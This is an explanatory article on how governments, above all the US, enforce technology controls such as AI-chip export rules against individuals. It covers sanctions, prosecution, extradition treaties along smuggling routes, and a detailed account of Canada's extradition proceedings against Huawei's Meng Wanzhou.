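# Arrests, Extradition and Personal Sanctions as Enforcement Tools for Technology Controls

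## Why do states pursue individuals to enforce technology controls?

A technology control is a rule that forbids or licenses the transfer of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, users or uses. Governments use these rules to keep weapons parts, telecoms equipment, chipmaking machines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) chips away from rivals and buyers they distrust. They enforce the rules mostly at home, against exporters. But controlled goods are usually diverted abroad, often by people who have never visited the country whose law they are breaking, so a few governments, above all that of the United States, pursue those people individually. These governments freeze the suspects' money, charge them with crimes, and ask other states to arrest and extradite them. In the best-known case, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese telecoms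 company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the US, which alleged bank fraud tied to Huawei's business in Iran.

### How an export control works

Most technology controls apply at the point of export. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the customer and the intended use. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Chinese firms routinely buy older, low-end American chips. Chips above certain performance thresholds, however, need a licence.

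A seller who needs a licence applies to BIS, stating what the goods are, the quantity, who will receive them and for what purpose. Officials can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. They follow a published review policy, which may call for case-by-case review on the merits or set a presumption of denial. Approval is very unlikely under a presumption of denial, so the review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for the H200, a powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia, but moved applications for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia was legally selling H200s there within the year.

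US export controls continue to apply after the first sale. American officials hold that "the law follows the goods", a phrase that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes from government guidance to foreign firms. A Malaysian trader who resells an American server to a buyer in Shanghai without the necessary licence breaks US law, even if no American had any part in the resale. Lawyers call this extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning that a state applies its law to conduct or people outside its territory. Chinese officials call the US version "long-arm jurisdiction". Since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself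 is located.

### Why controlled goods leak

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through distributors, who mostly sell to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors but describe many small resellers scattered around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. BIS interprets that word fairly strictly, so a seller who sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions and may not choose to remain ignorant. Still, a seller who asks and is told a plausible lie has usually done enough to avoid liability.

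Smugglers disguise who the real buyer is. Usually a broker sets up or hires a front company, which orders servers and signs a certificate naming itself as the final user. The goods travel lawfully, or apparently so, to a third country, where someone repacks them and sends them on to the real buyer, a practice called transshipment. One lawyer told Gerut that Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives are typical stops on the way to Russia or China. The front company can also be in the US. Prosecutors in Florida allege that two men used a sham property company in Tampa to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

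Smuggling chips into China pays because the controls make them scarce there, which raises the price. "The money is just too good," Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that tracks grey-market chips, told Gerut. The chance of detection is also modest. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that export controls work only if someone can check who uses a chip after the sale and notice when it moves through a third country, and that the controls provide no means of doing either. Smugglers forge shipping documents and may stage inspections. In a 2026 case, prosecutors allege that visitors were shown rows of dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. BIS has a small budget and old technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short.

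### The enforcement ladder

Governments have eight main ways of responding, from a written refusal to the forced transfer of a person across a border. Officials often use several at once and need not follow a set order.

Refusing a licence is the mildest way to enforce technology controls. It blocks a deal by an applicant who was trying to follow the rules, but it has no effect on someone who never applied.

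BIS can also impose a civil penalty through its own administrative procedure, without proving that the violation was deliberate. As of January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $252 million against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for shipping machines worth half that amount to China through a Korean subsidiary. A company with factories and shareholders in the US has to pay such a fine, but a broker in Shenzhen or Dubai with a rented office and a nearly empty company account can ignore it, because BIS cannot simply seize property abroad. If a front company deceived the manufacturer, there may be nobody else to fine.

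A government can also restrict exports to named parties, as BIS does with its Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom suppliers may not send specified items without a licence. For some listed parties, as BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain, the agency's policy is to refuse licences for everything subject to the EAR, while for others the restriction covers fewer goods. A listing restricts shipments to the listed party but does not forbid buying from it. Listings can also be easy to evade. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia, which the listing did not cover unless BIS had listed the office too or the exporter had reason for suspicion. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to such offices and to companies that listed firms own, but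 about six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Even under the broader rule, a broker could evade a listing by registering a new company with a friend as its owner.

A denial order is harsher than a listing. It bars a company or person from taking part in any way in transactions that involve items subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from helping them evade it. BIS can also issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation, under a procedure set out in its *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*. A denial order can nearly put a manufacturer that depends on American parts out of business, as happened to the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE in 2018. It usually does little to stop a smuggler who already breaks the rules and hides behind other people's companies.

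Personal sanctions are imposed on a named individual without a trial. They include asset freezes, bans on transactions, visa bans and trade listings, such as an Entity List entry for a person. BIS describes Commerce, State and the Treasury as each keeping its own lists under its own legal powers. The Treasury's asset freezes have the widest effect, since Americans are barred from dealing with the person and foreign banks that need access to dollars tend to refuse them as well. Someone with savings in London and a child at an American university has a good deal to lose from sanctions, while someone whose money, family and customers are all in China may be barely affected.

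Prosecution is the first step that threatens prison. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The crime also covers anyone who wilfully attempts, conspires in, or aids and abets a violation, according to the statute's text as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. A broker who never owned a chip, signed a customs form or entered the US may therefore still have conspired with people who did. Prosecutors can also charge companies, such as the chip-design software firm Cadence, which made a plea agreement in July 2025, but companies cannot be imprisoned. Prosecution carries a heavier burden of proof, since prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully.

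An indictment alone does not put a defendant who is abroad in custody. For that, the US needs an arrest on request, in which another state's police detain the person, usually at an airport or border, on a charge of breaking American law. Extradition, the formal surrender of the person for trial or punishment, may follow hearings in that state's courts. Either step can fail, and neither is possible while the suspect stays in a country that will not cooperate.

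Local authorities almost always make the arrests that newspapers sometimes call "extraterritorial". International law forbids a state to exercise police powers on another's territory without consent, so an American agent in Kuala Lumpur has no police power to arrest a chip broker there. With the host government's agreement, agents abroad can visit customers and pass what they learn to the local police. Gerut reports that Congress has provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, and they will work within the same limits. In rare cases one state abducts a suspect from another, which violates the second state's sovereignty.

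States can pursue individuals to reach what milder measures miss. A front company costs little to replace, but the person behind it, who knows which reseller asks few questions and which buyer in China pays promptly, is harder to replace. That person also cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, as a company can with a fine. Even without an arrest, the fear of one may keep a broker from travelling. However, the scarcity that enriched one broker will keep attracting others, and those who never leave home face almost no risk.

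### US chip controls since 2022

Much of the current effort concerns AI chips, and the rules on these have changed often. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim, repeated in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. It tightened the controls a year later. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended licensing worldwide and added a control on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. It also halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, but reversed the decision three months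 later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200 if the US received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation in the third quarter of 2026 but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

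The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and tightened the controls again. Until then a Chinese company could lawfully rent computing power on restricted chips in a foreign data centre, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies such companies with computing power above a set threshold. BIS also began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, and formally removed the unenforced control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen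 Huang, had admitted to Congress after 11 hours of questioning that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). On 3 December he told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

US policy reversals make individual punishment harder to defend abroad. The Florida defendants allegedly tried to smuggle chips including H200s, which the US began licensing for China soon afterwards. An official in a third country who is asked to make an arrest may reasonably wonder how dangerous the goods were.

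A government that uses these tools, or helps another use them, has to consider whether they work and how much they damage diplomatic relations. They work if fewer controlled goods reach the people they are meant to be kept from. Arrest figures are a poor measure of this because they count only the shipments and people that the authorities found, and so miss successful smuggling. China's embassy in Washington told Gerut that the US was "overstretching the concept of national security", and Beijing has done much more than complain. A state that had no quarrel of its own may also be harmed. China detained two Canadians days after Canada arrested Meng.

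## How can a state charge someone abroad, and how does extradition work?

To have a chip broker arrested in Kuala Lumpur, a US prosecutor needs a US law that applies to the broker and a charge that a Malaysian court will recognise. The first is easy to find because US export rules apply almost anywhere. The charge is harder, because foreign courts tend to be most doubtful about the US rules that reach furthest abroad, so prosecutors often charge brokers with lying instead.

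### Grounds for jurisdiction

The least disputed basis for charging someone abroad is territory, since a state may punish crimes committed on its own soil. American courts accept a case even if only part of the crime took place in the US. A broker in Shenzhen who emails a false end-user certificate to a distributor in California, or pays in dollars that clear through a New York bank, has done part of the crime there. Prosecutors rely on such links in the Huawei case. They allege that the company misled US banks about its business in Iran, which it ran through the Hong Kong shell company Skycom, and that more than $100 million entered the US financial system as a result. Huawei pleaded not guilty and argued, among other things, that the charges reached too far outside the US. In 2025 Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss 13 of the 16 counts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects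 bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei*. She decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed.

Nationality is nearly as secure a basis for jurisdiction, since a state may regulate its own citizens wherever they live. Since October 2022, US rules have barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if none of the factory's machines are American. The US can therefore charge an American engineer in Shanghai who breaks these rules, but it needs another basis to charge a Malaysian reseller.

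Some states, including the US, also claim jurisdiction over acts abroad that harm them at home, under what lawyers call the effects doctrine. In a report printed in the U.S. Senate's *Extradition Treaty with Malaysia* (1996), the State Department explained that the US frequently requests the extradition of fugitives who acted in foreign countries with the intent, "actual or implied", of affecting the US. This description fits drug traffickers well but chip smugglers less well, because the harm from smuggled chips, a somewhat stronger Chinese military in the future, is diffuse and hard to trace to one server.

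For chips, the most important ground for jurisdiction is control over the item itself, which continues under the EAR after the first sale. A foreign owner may need a licence to ship the item from one foreign country to another (a re-export), or even to sell it to a new user in the same country. The rules also cover foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, normally 25% but lower or zero for some goods and destinations.

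The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers certain goods made entirely abroad if their makers used specified American technology or software, or machines that are products of that technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such machines. BIS used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from chips that Taiwanese factories made to Huawei's designs, and in 2022 it wrote a version for advanced chips bound for China. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a chip may travel from there to Malaysia and on to Shenzhen without entering the US. Item-based rules let American prosecutors treat the shipment from Malaysia to Shenzhen as a crime.

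### The dispute over item-based jurisdiction

American officials defend these rules as conditions of sale. Every exporting state limits what it sells and to whom, and those limits would be worthless if buyers could freely resell the goods abroad. Nobody has to buy American technology, and those who do often sign commitments about how they will use it. International law has also long let states punish some acts abroad that threaten their security, such as counterfeiting their currency. And the US enforces the rules without sending its police abroad, by closing its own market to offenders, trying people in its own courts, and asking other governments for help, which they can refuse.

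Critics reply that goods have no nationality. The European Community took this position in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and a Dutch court held that the American order did not bind a Dutch firm with an American parent. Washington withdrew the measures within months. Critics argue that a Malaysian company trading with a Chinese one answers to Malaysian law. Malaysia may have deliberately permitted the trade, and a US prosecution overrides that choice. They add that a reseller three steps down the chain has made no promise to anyone in the US. Chinese officials make the same complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction", and in 2026 China issued a decree to counter foreign jurisdiction that it considers improper.

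The American claim to jurisdiction seems strongest for a server that a buyer obtained by signing a false promise about its use, and weakest for a chip that a Taiwanese factory made to a Chinese design. No international court has settled the question, and it comes up case by case in the courts of whichever state receives an extradition request.

### What prosecutors charge

American prosecutors rarely rely on an export charge alone. They can choose among several federal offences, each with its own maximum sentence.

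| Offence | What it covers in a technology case | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Violating ECRA | Exporting or re-exporting without a required licence, or conspiring to | 20 years |
| Violating the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute | Breaking sanctions, or causing someone else (such as a US bank) to break them | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Sending goods out of the US contrary to law | 10 years |
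| Wire fraud | Using emails or bank transfers in a scheme to get money or goods by lying | 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank |
| Bank fraud | Deceiving a bank to obtain money or property it holds | 30 years |
| False statements | Lying to a federal agency, for example about who will receive the goods | 5 years |
| Money laundering | Among other things, sending money into the US to promote a crime | 20 years |

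One diverted server can support most of these charges. Suppose a broker in Shenzhen uses a front company in Texas to order a server for a university in Thailand that knows nothing about it. The server goes to Bangkok and then to China. Exporting it without a licence violates ECRA, and sending it out of the country illegally is also smuggling. The export declaration that names the university is a false statement. The emails that persuaded the manufacturer to sell may be wire fraud, even though the manufacturer was paid in full, because the US Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that fraud does not require intent to cause the victim financial loss. If the broker also lies to a bank about the customer, prosecutors may add bank fraud. The payment from China can count as money laundering. If the server ends up in Iran, IEEPA may apply too.

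Prosecutors can bring many counts over a few shipments, as they did in the Florida case over the sham property company. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors alleged two completed exports, totalling 400 Nvidia A100 chips, and two more that investigators stopped. They charged Hon Ning Ho, one of four defendants, with five counts under ECRA, three of smuggling and ten of money laundering, including the conspiracy counts. The maximum terms add up to 330 years, though American judges usually sentence far below such totals.

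Prosecutors can also use charges that carry shorter maximum sentences. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export in a scheme that involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and faced at most ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. In the same investigation, Benlin Yuan faces up to 20 years on a charge of conspiring to violate ECRA. Fanyue Gong, whose workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", faces up to ten years for conspiracy to smuggle. Police arrested Yuan, Gong and all the Florida defendants inside the US, so no foreign judge had to assess the charges.

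### From sealed charge to surrender

A case against someone abroad often begins in secret. A grand jury approves an indictment, or a judge issues a warrant, and the court seals the papers so that the suspect keeps travelling. *International Extradition And Related Matters*, a Justice Department manual for federal prosecutors, requires them to send every request through the department's Office of International Affairs rather than directly to foreign police, because unauthorised requests cause "serious diplomatic difficulties".

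If officials know where a suspect is and think they may flee, they ask for provisional arrest, which is urgent detention under an extradition treaty before the full request is ready. The US then has between 30 days and three months, depending on the treaty, to deliver the full request. Japan allows 45 days, the Netherlands 60, and Malaysia 60 with a possible extension of 30. If the request is late, the suspect may go free, but police can usually arrest them again once it arrives. The department prefers to file the full request from the start when the suspect seems unlikely to flee, because rushing leads to mistakes that damage the case.

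If officials do not know where a suspect is, they can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a red notice, which alerts police forces around the world. A red notice is not an arrest warrant, but many countries will detain someone on the basis of one alone. Requesting one also commits American prosecutors to producing extradition papers on time, in the local court's language, wherever the suspect is arrested.

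The State Department sends the formal request as a diplomatic note, along with the text of the laws, the charge and warrant, evidence of the suspect's identity, and the prosecutor's affidavit setting out the facts. A judge in the requested state then holds a hearing, which does not determine guilt. Under the Japanese and Malaysian treaties, the judge decides whether there is probable cause, roughly the standard for an arrest in the US. The American prosecutor normally cannot appear, so lawyers for the requested state present the case and much depends on the affidavit.

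If the judge approves, a minister usually decides whether to hand the person over. In Singapore, for example, the court commits the suspect to prison to await the minister's warrant. The suspect can normally appeal or ask for review, and the Justice Department tells its prosecutors that delays are common even though few defences succeed. When the appeals are over, US marshals collect the prisoner. Some suspects consent to extradition to avoid months in a foreign jail.

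### Bars to surrender

The judge's main question is whether the conduct is a crime in both states, a requirement called double criminality. The two laws need not have the same name or scope. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm, American courts ask only whether the particular act is criminal in both countries. Some other states have read the rule more strictly and in the past could find no equivalent for American conspiracy or racketeering charges. Newer treaties solve part of this problem. Malaysia, for example, has no general conspiracy statute but agreed to extradite for conspiracy if the underlying offence qualifies. President Reagan's letter to the Senate about the Thai treaty, published by the Reagan Library (1984), mentions a similar clause, which he wanted for drug cases.

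Whether a state must extradite someone can depend on where the crime took place. Under Article VI of the *Treaty on Extradition between the United States of America and Japan* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), Japan must surrender someone for an offence committed outside the US only if Japanese law would punish the same offence committed outside Japan, or if the suspect is American. A Japanese court dealing with a foreigner who resold American chips from an office in Osaka would therefore have to decide whether Japan punishes foreigners who resell Japanese goods overseas. The Dutch treaty has a similar test. Malaysia may refuse when its own law would not punish such conduct abroad, or when it considers that the offence happened within its own jurisdiction, but in the second case it must pass the case to its own prosecutors. The Congressional Research Service found modern US treaties about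 evenly divided between those that require extradition wherever the crime took place and those that allow or require refusal when the two states disagree about extraterritorial jurisdiction.

Most extradition treaties exclude political offences. American courts limit these to crimes committed in the course of a war, revolution or rebellion, so an illegal chip sale would not qualify. A smuggling suspect has a better chance under the related rule against politically motivated requests, by arguing that the US is using criminal law to hold back a rival's industry. Under the Malaysian treaty, the government, rather than a judge, decides whether a request is politically motivated.

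Many states will not surrender their own citizens, which the Congressional Research Service calls "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". Treaties that allow this refusal often require the state to consider prosecuting the person at home.

Human rights law can also prevent extradition. The UN Convention against Torture forbids sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would face torture. Few chip defendants could show that risk in the US, but some states ask for a promise that the sentence will not be for life or will not exceed a set length. Such a promise matters more when a defendant faces 18 counts. The Dutch government may also refuse extradition on humanitarian grounds because of a suspect's age or health.

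Under the rule of specialty, the US may try an extradited person only for the offences for which the other state granted extradition, unless that state agrees to more. American courts disagree about whether the defendant can invoke the rule or only the surrendering government can. Some have also let judges consider a barred offence in sentencing, so a charge that a foreign court rejected may still lengthen the prison term.

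### Why export charges are the weak point

An export offence consists of shipping something without a particular government's permission. Unlike murder, which is a crime everywhere, selling a server to a customer in Shenzhen is a crime only where the law requires a licence, and few countries make it a crime to ignore an American licence requirement. The requested state may not control that model of chip. Even if it does, its law protects its own licensing system, and a judge has to decide whether breaching the American system is comparable. Extradition is hardest for a re-export that never passed through US territory, because the requested state may reject US jurisdiction as well as the offence.

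Fraud charges avoid most of this, because every legal system punishes people who obtain goods or money by lying, and smugglers often lie to manufacturers, shippers and banks. In 2010 the US charged four Singaporeans over exports of military antennas and radio modules. Its extradition request listed 12 counts, including smuggling and illegal exports to Iran. For two of the four, Singapore's Attorney-General asked the courts to approve only the count of conspiracy to defraud the US, according to the Singapore High Court (2012). The lower court ruled for extradition in February 2012. The U.S. Embassy in Singapore's *Singaporeans Extradition Case* (2012) welcomed the ruling and described the charges as violations of laws "relating to fraud" involving unlawful exports. The accused then applied to the High Court.

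Charging fraud has its own drawbacks. Under the specialty rule, a suspect surrendered only for fraud cannot stand trial for the illegal export unless the surrendering state consents. Defence lawyers can also argue that the fraud charge is really an export charge, though a Canadian judge rejected that argument in Meng Wanzhou's case in 2020.

Extradition on export charges can also succeed. The treaties with Japan and the Netherlands both list export offences as extraditable, provided that both countries punish them. Singapore has moved away from a fixed list of crimes. In *Extradition Amendment Bill*, her speech on the change, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim explained that any offence with a maximum sentence of two years or more would qualify, with some exclusions. A country's courts can extradite more easily on American export charges when its own export controls are closer to the American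 ones.

### Treaties along the chip routes

The U.S. Code's *Scope and limitation of chapter* (2022) lists extradition treaties with most of the places through which smuggled chips pass. It still includes the agreement with Hong Kong, which is suspended. Lee (2020) reported in *US suspends extradition and tax agreements with Hong Kong* that the US suspended it in August 2020 in response to the national security law Beijing had imposed there. Hong Kong suspended it too on 20 August, on instructions from Beijing, along with an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases. In *Suspension of agreement on surrender of fugitive offenders*, the Hong Kong government accused Washington of having "politicised juridical co-operation".

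| Place | Extradition treaty with the US in force? | Can it surrender its own nationals to the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | No | No, Chinese law forbids it |
| Hong Kong | Suspended by both sides since 2020 | Not under the suspended agreement |
| Taiwan | No | No, Taiwanese law forbids it |
| Singapore | Yes (1931 treaty with Britain, still applied) | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes (signed 1995) | Yes, at the government's discretion |
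| Thailand | Yes (signed 1983) | Yes, at the government's discretion |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No, the constitution forbids it |
| Japan | Yes (signed 1978) | Yes, at the government's discretion |
| Netherlands | Yes (signed 1980, amended 2004) | Yes, under the condition explained below |
| Italy | Yes (signed 1983, amended 2006) | Yes |
| Canada | Yes (signed 1971, since amended) | Yes |

Singapore inherited its treaty from Britain, and neither side in the extradition case *In the matter of Chester YANG Yang, Jr* disputed that it still applied. Italy's constitution, as quoted in CJAD's legal database entry *Extradition*, allows citizens to be extradited only where a treaty expressly provides for it, as the US treaty does. Under the *Extradition Treaty* (1984) in the United Nations Treaty Series, the Netherlands may not refuse to surrender a citizen on grounds of nationality alone as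 long as it and the US have a treaty on carrying out each other's sentences. Both countries have joined a Council of Europe convention under which prisoners can serve their sentences at home.

The nationality rules protect people only from extradition by their own state. A Chinese broker is safe from extradition in China but could be arrested at an airport in Bangkok, Tokyo or Milan and extradited. Most of the buyers are in China, but many of the resellers, warehouses and shipping agents are in countries that extradite, so the intermediaries in much of the trade are easier to extradite than the buyers.

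The United Arab Emirates is an exception among the transit countries because it has no extradition treaty with the US. Some states extradite without a treaty, but most of those want a promise that the other side would do the same. The US could not promise to hand over a smuggler, because without a treaty American law allows it to surrender people only for violent crimes against Americans abroad, and never its own citizens or permanent residents.

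### Luring and other routes

When extradition is unavailable, American officials can ask a country to deport the suspect under its immigration law. This works only for people who are not its citizens, but it is often quicker because the country does not have to accept the American charge, only decide that the person may no longer stay.

Officials can also lure suspects out of a country where they are safe, for example with an invitation to a party or a business meeting, so that police can arrest them in the US, in international waters or in a third country. American courts generally accept this because, under a doctrine that dates from 1886, how a defendant came before the court does not affect its power to try them. The Supreme Court applied this even to abduction in *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), after US agents had paid for the kidnapping of a Mexican doctor whom they suspected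 of helping to torture an American drug agent. It held that the extradition treaty with Mexico did not rule out other ways of bringing him to trial.

Mexico protested strongly at the kidnapping, and some countries regard a lure as an infringement of their sovereignty or even a crime. Federal prosecutors therefore need a senior official's approval for a lure, and the department's advance approval for anything resembling the Mexican operation. If agents trick a broker into flying from Shanghai to a third country, that country may refuse to extradite because of the trick, and the broker can then go home knowing about the charge.

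## What happened after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief?

Meng Wanzhou landed in Vancouver on 1 December 2018 to change planes on the way from Hong Kong to Mexico. She owned two homes in the city, and American agents did not have to lure her there. Canadian police had a warrant ready and arrested her. Her lawyers contested nearly every step of the extradition for almost three years. The judge had still not decided whether to send her to New York when prosecutors there agreed to suspend the charges, and she flew home to China. Huawei went on trial in Brooklyn five years later, and the jury heard an admission that Meng had made in order to leave Canada.

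### The presentation to HSBC

The case grew out of Huawei's dealings with HSBC, a London-based bank whose American subsidiary cleared dollar payments for Huawei companies. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia set out the American allegations in a 2020 ruling, *United States v. Meng*, which the Chinese web portal NetEase republished in *孟晚舟案* ("The Meng Wanzhou case"). In December 2012, HSBC had agreed to pay well over a billion dollars for breaching US sanctions, including those on Iran. It did so under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend charges and later drop them if the defendant meets agreed conditions. One condition was that HSBC not break the sanctions again.

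In the same month, Reuters reported that Skycom, Huawei's alleged shell company, had offered American computer equipment to an Iranian telecoms company and had close ties to Huawei. In January 2013, Reuters reported that Meng had sat on Skycom's board in 2008 and 2009, and before that had been secretary of a Huawei holding company that owned all of Skycom's shares.

HSBC asked Huawei to explain. Meng requested a meeting with a senior HSBC executive, and they met on 22 August 2013 in the back room of a Hong Kong restaurant. She spoke in Chinese through an interpreter and showed a PowerPoint presentation. According to the US, she told the executive that Huawei's operations in Iran complied strictly with American sanctions and that Skycom was an ordinary business partner. She allegedly said that Huawei had once held shares in Skycom, and that she had joined its board, only to make sure that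 Skycom followed the rules. She allegedly added that Huawei had since sold the shares and that she had resigned from the board.

Prosecutors alleged that Huawei still controlled Skycom. Skycom's employees had Huawei badges and email addresses, Huawei employees signed for its bank accounts, and the company that bought the shares had paid for them with Huawei's money. HSBC's global risk committee relied on Meng's assurances when it decided in March 2014 to keep Huawei as a client, and about a month later the bank offered Huawei a $900 million credit facility. Because the meeting took place in Hong Kong, American jurisdiction rested largely on HSBC's dollar payments.

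### The arrest and the American request

A federal court in Brooklyn issued a sealed warrant for Meng's arrest on 22 August 2018, exactly five years after the restaurant meeting. When she landed in Vancouver that December, Canada Border Services Agency officers searched her luggage and questioned her for about three hours. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) then arrested her. On 11 December a judge released her on bail of C$10 million, on condition that she give up her passports and accept electronic monitoring.

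The arrest was provisional, so the US had 60 days to send a full extradition request. It did so on 28 January 2019, two days before the deadline. That day prosecutors also unsealed an indictment that charged Meng with bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit both. They charged Huawei, but not Meng, with breaking sanctions. On 28 February Canada's justice minister authorised an extradition hearing and named fraud as the corresponding Canadian crime. Relying on fraud seemed to let prosecutors avoid asking a Canadian court to enforce American sanctions, but the defence argued that they were still asking it to do so.

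### Was the alleged lie a crime in Canada?

Canadian judges test double criminality by asking whether the suspect's conduct would have been a crime if it had happened in Canada. Fraud under Canadian law requires a dishonest act that causes a "deprivation," but the victim does not have to lose any money. A dishonest act that puts the victim's economic interests at real risk is enough.

Meng's lawyers said that no such risk could have existed in Canada. Both sides agreed that the relevant law was Canada's law on 28 February 2019, when the minister authorised the hearing. Canada had banned financial services to Iran at the time of the restaurant meeting but had repealed the ban about three years before the authorisation. A Canadian bank that unknowingly served a company with an Iranian business would therefore have faced no penalty. The lawyers argued that if HSBC and the meeting had been in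 Canada, any lie Meng told could not have caused the bank a loss, so it would not have been fraud. They added that Canada had deliberately dropped its sanctions and that the US was using a fraud charge to make Canada enforce a policy it had rejected.

Lawyers for Canada's attorney general, who presented the American case, responded first with an argument that did not rely on sanctions. They said Meng's alleged lie had deprived HSBC of the facts it needed to judge a client, which would put any bank at risk. If that failed, they argued, the judge could consider American sanctions as part of the circumstances, to explain why the lie mattered to the bank, without treating them as Canadian law.

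On 27 May 2020 Holmes rejected the first answer and accepted the second. She found that every danger to HSBC in the American evidence came from sanctions, whether it was a fine, a criminal charge or the embarrassment of serving a client that broke the rules. Prosecutors expected one banker to testify that the truth about Skycom would have been "material" to HSBC's decision, but Holmes concluded that this, too, referred to sanctions. She therefore agreed with the defence that the fraud allegation depended on American law, but held that a Canadian judge could consider foreign law as part of the background when assessing a lie. In a later ruling, quoted in vLex's *United States v. Meng* (2020), she repeated that US sanctions were part of the facts behind the alleged fraud.

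Ordinary fraud cases suggest that Holmes was right. Suppose a company persuades a Toronto bank to finance a mine abroad and hides the fact that the local government has revoked the mine's licence. The bank's money is at risk only because of a foreign law that has no Canadian equivalent, yet few people would doubt that the company defrauded the bank. If judges had to ignore foreign law, companies could lie freely about any legal trouble abroad. Holmes wrote that fraud has "a vast potential scope" (quoted in Peters & Peters, *Canadian court rules charges against Meng Wanzhou pass 'double criminality' test*, 2020), and she worried that the defence's approach would artificially narrow it in extradition cases.

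The comparison with the mine is imperfect, however, because in that example one government revoked the licence and another prosecuted the lie. In Meng's case the US created the danger to HSBC by threatening banks with penalties, then charged a customer with exposing a bank to those penalties. Any state whose currency or market foreign banks need could likewise use its own rules to bring fraud charges over conduct abroad. Meng's lawyers argued that the US had no real interest in private dealings between a foreign bank and a foreign citizen on the other side of the world. Under Holmes's ruling, a Canadian court could still refuse extradition if the foreign law behind the charge were fundamentally opposed to Canadian values, a safeguard that NetEase's introduction to the ruling also describes. That would stop an extradition based on a repressive law but not one based on a policy that Canada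 merely disagrees with.

The ruling weakens double criminality as a protection against other countries' trade rules, but only for people who lie. A trader who sold goods to Iran without deceiving anyone could still argue that Canada had no matching crime. The ruling is also harder to apply to chip smugglers. HSBC risked a loss because it had promised in 2012 not to break sanctions again. A manufacturer deceived by a front company is paid and usually isn't liable for the diversion, so a Canadian court might find no real risk of loss, and so no fraud. An American court could convict on the same facts under *Kousisis*.

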